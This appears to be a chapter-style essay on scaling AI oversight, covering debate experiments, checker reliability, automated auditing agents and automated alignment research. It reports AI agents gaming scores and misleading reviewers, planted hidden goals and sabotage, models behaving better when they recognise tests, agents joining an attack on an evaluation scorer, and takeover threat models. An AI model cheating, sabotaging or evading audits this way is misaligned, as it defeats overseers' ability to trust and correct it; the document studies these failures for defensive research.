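People may respond to debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

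Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from only one side made no significant difference. When several people cast weighted votes after the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The human result is encouraging, but the percentages suggest that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, which isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate helped people abandon false beliefs, but the result doesn't show that they could reliably tell which model was right. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, though the improvement they measured there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

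### Checking a model that is usually right

In those debates, each side was equally likely to be right. In practice, an overseer usually checks a system with a good record, which can make people too willing to believe it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right.

In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 3-point loss in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point gain on the rest. A developer that cares mainly about catching serious faults might still accept that trade-off.

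In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with a guide the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. More time and evidence therefore don't necessarily make a person a better overseer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

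A person can outperform a model without any skill at checking it by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time both on those questions and on the others. The person's accuracy is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%. With a newer model that is right 95% of the time, the same person reaches 96%, so the advantage shrinks from five percentage points to one. An early success for a team of people and AI may therefore be poor evidence that people will be able to oversee more capable systems.

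### Stronger models and subtler errors

Giving AI checkers more compute doesn't necessarily let them keep up with better models either. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge samples of one another's answers without seeing the correct solutions. When stronger models wrote the answers, the checkers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones.

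A checker's effect on the reliability of accepted work depends on the ratio between these two kinds of acceptance. If the odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, then

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted/share of wrong answers accepted).

The next table uses invented figures to show how a stronger model can make fewer errors but get more of them past the same checker.

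| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 92% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80% | 40% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 82% | 86% |
| All answers that are wrong and accepted | 10% | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues found that a weaker model could perform almost as well as a stronger one when the same checker filtered both models' answers. In one comparison, filtering reduced the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one by about three quarters.

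How much a stronger checker helps depends on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, the better a model was at solving them, the better it was at checking them. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a certain threshold. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters, because neither helped much. These models are now old, but the results are a reason not to assume that a larger checker always brings steady gains. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but that they are also better critics.

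#### Many attempts with an imperfect check

A developer can also use inference compute to generate many answers and keep the ones a checker accepts. Accepted answers are most likely to be wrong on problems the model rarely solves. If 1% of its answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, only about 4% of the accepted answers are right. Generating a million answers instead of a hundred doesn't change that percentage. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with factoring or proving a correctly stated theorem in Lean, the developer can safely use as much compute as it likes to search for one that passes.

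Combining checkers can narrow this difference. If the developer used three such checkers with independent errors and required all of them to accept an answer, 48% of the accepted answers would be right, up from 4%. The checkers would also reject 27% of the right answers, but the developer could make up for that by generating more answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) develops this idea, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as combining weak verifiers to approach the performance of strong ones. The gain is smaller when the checkers share errors, as frontier models often do.

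### Which kinds of work have cheap checks

Checking takes the least compute when a task has a precise goal and the result contains the evidence that it is correct. Factoring and formal proofs meet both conditions, as do some optimisation problems, where a solver can supply a certificate that no better solution exists. Software only partly meets them. An overseer can run a program's tests with little compute, but passing them doesn't show that the program works on untested inputs.

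Debate could help with tasks where a large disagreement comes down to a small fact. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, one model writes a large code change and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. They trace the dispute to a library, then to its documentation, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

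Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and difficult value judgements among the tasks that most need better oversight, because these tasks have no answer key. They also warn that a judge may find it harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning in such work than in mathematics.

Some parts of a research plan are much easier to check than others. Suppose a model proposes six months of experiments on a new battery material. An overseer can easily confirm that the papers it cites exist and that the budget adds up, and a critic might point out a missing control that the judge can recognise as a mistake. But whether the material is a better bet than the alternatives depends on many uncertain judgements, and there may be no single fact that settles them. Even running the experiments might not settle the question, because a good bet can fail. To find out whether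 a rival plan would have done better, the developer would have to carry out that plan too, which would take as much work as the original research.

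## AI auditors and automated safety research

Developers can also use compute to strengthen an overseer indirectly, by running AI workers that look for faults in models and invent better ways to find and fix them. A larger monitor uses extra compute every time it reads something, whereas the research behind a discovery only has to be done once. If AI workers find a simple test for a fault that monitors miss, even an old trusted model may be able to run that test on the newest flagship model.

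### How an automated audit works

In an automated audit, an AI agent investigates another model and reports suspected hidden faults. Researchers test such agents by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the agent finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers trained the model to have the behaviour and how they trained it not to admit it.

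One of the behaviours is a bias against AI regulation that shows only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. An audit of that model goes roughly like this:

1. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the model and looks for anything odd. It keeps a research log and a list of hypotheses. General questions usually reveal nothing about this bias.
2. It looks inside the model. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activations down into features that have recognisable meanings. Even on generic questions, some of the active features concern AI governance and criticism of government.
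3. The agent now suspects that the model has unusual opinions about AI policy. It asks about particular laws until it can see that the model objects to regulation of AI but not of other things.
4. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to reduce its list to ten predictions. Another model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour.

On one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat and in 8 when it also had the autoencoder. With a tool that describes activations in plain language, it found the bias in 14. But it didn't need to see inside the model, since it succeeded in 15 audits with each of two tools that had a second model write many varied prompts for it.

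Allowing ten predictions is generous, because nobody knows the answer in a real audit. A developer would have to investigate all ten, and most or all of them would be wrong.

### What auditing agents find and miss

Anthropic introduced three auditing agents in 2025. The first was an investigator that could chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its activations. Anthropic tested it on a model with a hidden goal. Three of four human teams had already found that goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

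Running audits in parallel is an easy way to turn inference compute into better oversight. If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. But something still has to pick out the right hypothesis, and investigators built on the same model may all settle on the same wrong one.

The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to review many suspicious transcripts.

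In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for audits of this third kind. A user writes a short "seed" instruction, and an auditor model acts out the situation for the model under test, inventing tools and their results. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 seeds brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse among 14 frontier models. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it with a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 seeds.

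AuditBench shows how much the choice of tool matters. These are the average success rates across all its models.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model writing varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse because they distracted it. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. Agents also neglected useful tools, never using text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. They could also miss the significance of evidence they had, as when Petri's summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic and the agent attributed this to flattery.

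How the audited model was trained mattered at least as much. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a future flagship model with a hidden fault would resemble, so a developer can't assume that the 58% would apply to it.

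Cheap AI labour made the benchmark possible. AI auditors used 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 attempts at each combination, for a total of 11,648 audits. Human teams could not have done this, because a team can't repeat an audit once it has learned the answer. Researchers can now test a new auditing tool on known faults, as they do with a new monitor, and improve it.

### Evidence lost in the summary

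Anthropic also tested its own pre-release audit, with a human in charge. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

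The automated auditor's overall scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had nearly always scored those transcripts correctly, but combining thousands of results hid the evidence. For example, if 1,990 transcripts average 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour and ten transcripts of outright sabotage score 10, the overall average is 2.04. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. He had less than four seconds per transcript, so he needed the auditor to choose which ones to read.

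Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the test easier. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder than usual to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones.

Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident faced a similar problem with real records. METR, one of the investigating organisations, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A person reading one message or file every minute, for 40 hours a week, would need 29 weeks to read them all, but METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack.

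Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was one of the investigators. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that he jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output, because there was too much data to understand events without relying on AI. (The article's figure of almost 12,000 agents is ten times METR's and is probably a mistake.) METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

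An AI investigator could lose a crucial message in a summary, as Anthropic's auditor did, or a dishonest agent could try to mislead it. The software blogger Simon Willison raises the second possibility in Cadena 3's article and would prefer detailed logs that ordinary software can search. Such logs would have helped identify which systems the agents contacted, using very little compute, but they would be less useful for working out why 700 agents joined in.

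### Models that recognise a test

An audit is also misleading if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. In the worst case, it never misbehaves in a test it recognises. If it recognises a share *w* of the tests and misbehaves in a share *m* of situations otherwise, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = *m* × (1 − *w*).

If the true rate were 1%, the audit would measure 0.9% if the model recognised 10% of the tests and 0.1% if it recognised 90%. Running more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

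In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned 9.6% of the time that it might be undergoing a test. The rate could be higher in audits, because a situation invented by an auditor model may be easier to recognise as a test than a real task is.

Auditors are trying to make their tests more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against test awareness and 70 new scenarios. In a separate study, Anthropic gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments, which raised a measure of how often its audits passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audited models cheated at about the same rate as before. Perhaps they hadn't been adjusting their behaviour to the tests, or perhaps they could still recognise the improved ones.

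Compute can also help make audits more realistic. Researchers have had a model criticise and rewrite the auditor's messages before it sends them, and have run audits inside the software that real coding agents use. Together these changes tripled the realism score and made models mention being tested much less often. More rounds of criticism improved the results further. But a more capable target may notice smaller slips, so both sides seem to gain from compute here too.

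### Weak teachers and strong students

AI systems can also do research on oversight. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training for an early trial of this because success is easy to score. In this method, which goes back to a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The weaker model stands in for a human supervising a system more capable than people. The strong model can end up better than the weaker one if it already has the relevant knowledge and the answers, though often wrong, are enough to show it the task. If it learns to copy the weaker model's mistakes, it ends up no better.

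The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve this score for two small open-weight models. Two human researchers had spent seven days adapting known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. They shared results in a forum and did much better when each started from a different suggestion, even a vague one.

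The 0.97 result, which the agents achieved on chat tasks, did not fully generalize to other tasks. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, and their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this was a single simple trial, but also says that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

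Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research may move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

### Automated work on ten known failures

In August 2026, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents work directly on ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. The agents saw their scores and one another's results, and continued for up to 48 hours.

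The table gives the share of the distance to a perfect score that the best method covered.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits how a task is scored | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when a request is disguised | 67% |
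| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure is a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so uneven progress lowers it. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Most of these methods improved Petri audit results too.

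Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases are hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check could rule out only a collapse in capabilities.

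#### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Inference for a team of five agents over that time cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the training runs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

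Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea without ever seeing how it did, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents also had about 150 chances per failure, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard error of three points, the highest score would still be about eight points above the average.

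The agents' measured advantage also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison.

In a further test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human-written literature, and their methods mostly came from it. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique. The agents seem to be very good at tuning known ideas, useful work that takes up a lot of researchers' time.

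A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others tried to disguise forbidden training data or mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported depended on cheating. However, the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which future models may not provide.

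#### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

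The indirect route needs this kind of result, since a developer could repeat it with each new generation. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, at 156 and 158. Sonnet 5 was also improving the same score that Anthropic used for the comparison, while the released model's training had to cover much more than ten failures.

### The race with capability research

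Since the same AI workers can speed up capability research, developers have to decide how much of their labour goes to safety. OpenAI broke its promise of compute for its Superalignment team, which shows how easily safety work can get less than planned.

How much each kind of research speeds up depends on how much of it AI can do without waiting for people. If AI can do a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

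overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

In the invented example below, AI can do 95% of capability research but only 70% of safety research, because more of the safety results need human judgement.

| Speed of AI on the work it can do | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 6.9 times as fast | 2.7 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 16.8 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |
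| No limit | 20 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |

Both fields benefit from the same AI workers, but the difference between them grows as the workers get faster. In this example, extra compute for safety research does almost nothing past a certain point, because people can't check the results any sooner. The developer would do better to find ways to raise the 70%.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between "crisp" problems, which have a score, and "fuzzier" ones, which it says are more common in alignment research than in capability research. It hopes better weak-to-strong methods will help train agents to judge the fuzzy problems. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability for a related reason. Their agents could try 150 methods because each took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three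 days, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. New or very rare faults may have no benchmark for the agents to work on.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing increasingly capable AI systems from doing enormous harm. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* links his argument to the prospect that AI will do more and more of the work of making models smarter. Safety research would then fall behind if it continued at human speed, a fear Greenblatt describes as humanity being "left in the dust".

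Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is optimistic that this can work. He says frontier models are becoming more aligned with each generation. He doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than themselves, but he considers it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. That model could then work on aligning the smarter systems. Leike concedes that alignment is still "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

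The plan is circular, because a developer needs to know that the automated researcher is trustworthy before relying on its research into which models are trustworthy. Greenblatt points out that reinforcement learning discourages models from mentioning problems in their own work, because admitting them lowers the reward. The alignment researcher Seth Herd worries more about honest mistakes. He told Transformer that models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right, and that people will find the difference harder to notice as models improve. An automated researcher with either fault would be most dangerous on fuzzy problems, where no benchmark would expose the fault.

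Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and now leads the Alignment Research Center, gave a much more pessimistic account in three lectures in November 2026. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He says nobody has a model that can quantify this risk, but he feels that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover roughly as likely as not. He thinks people are already in an escalating conflict with the systems they build. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and says developers may need to slow down or stop.

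Leike and Christiano could both be right about the trend. The average model may misbehave less with each generation while the worst incidents become more serious, as they did in 2026. The success of Leike's plan depends more on the worst cases than on average behavior, because an automated researcher that sabotaged one project in a hundred could undo much of the benefit of the other 99.

The pace of AI progress also matters to Christiano's plan. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarises him as expecting much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. That would leave little time for the parts of safety research that compute speeds up least, such as trials that last for days and judgements that people must make themselves. A slowdown would give researchers more time for those parts, provided that developers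 continued safety work while holding back the rest.
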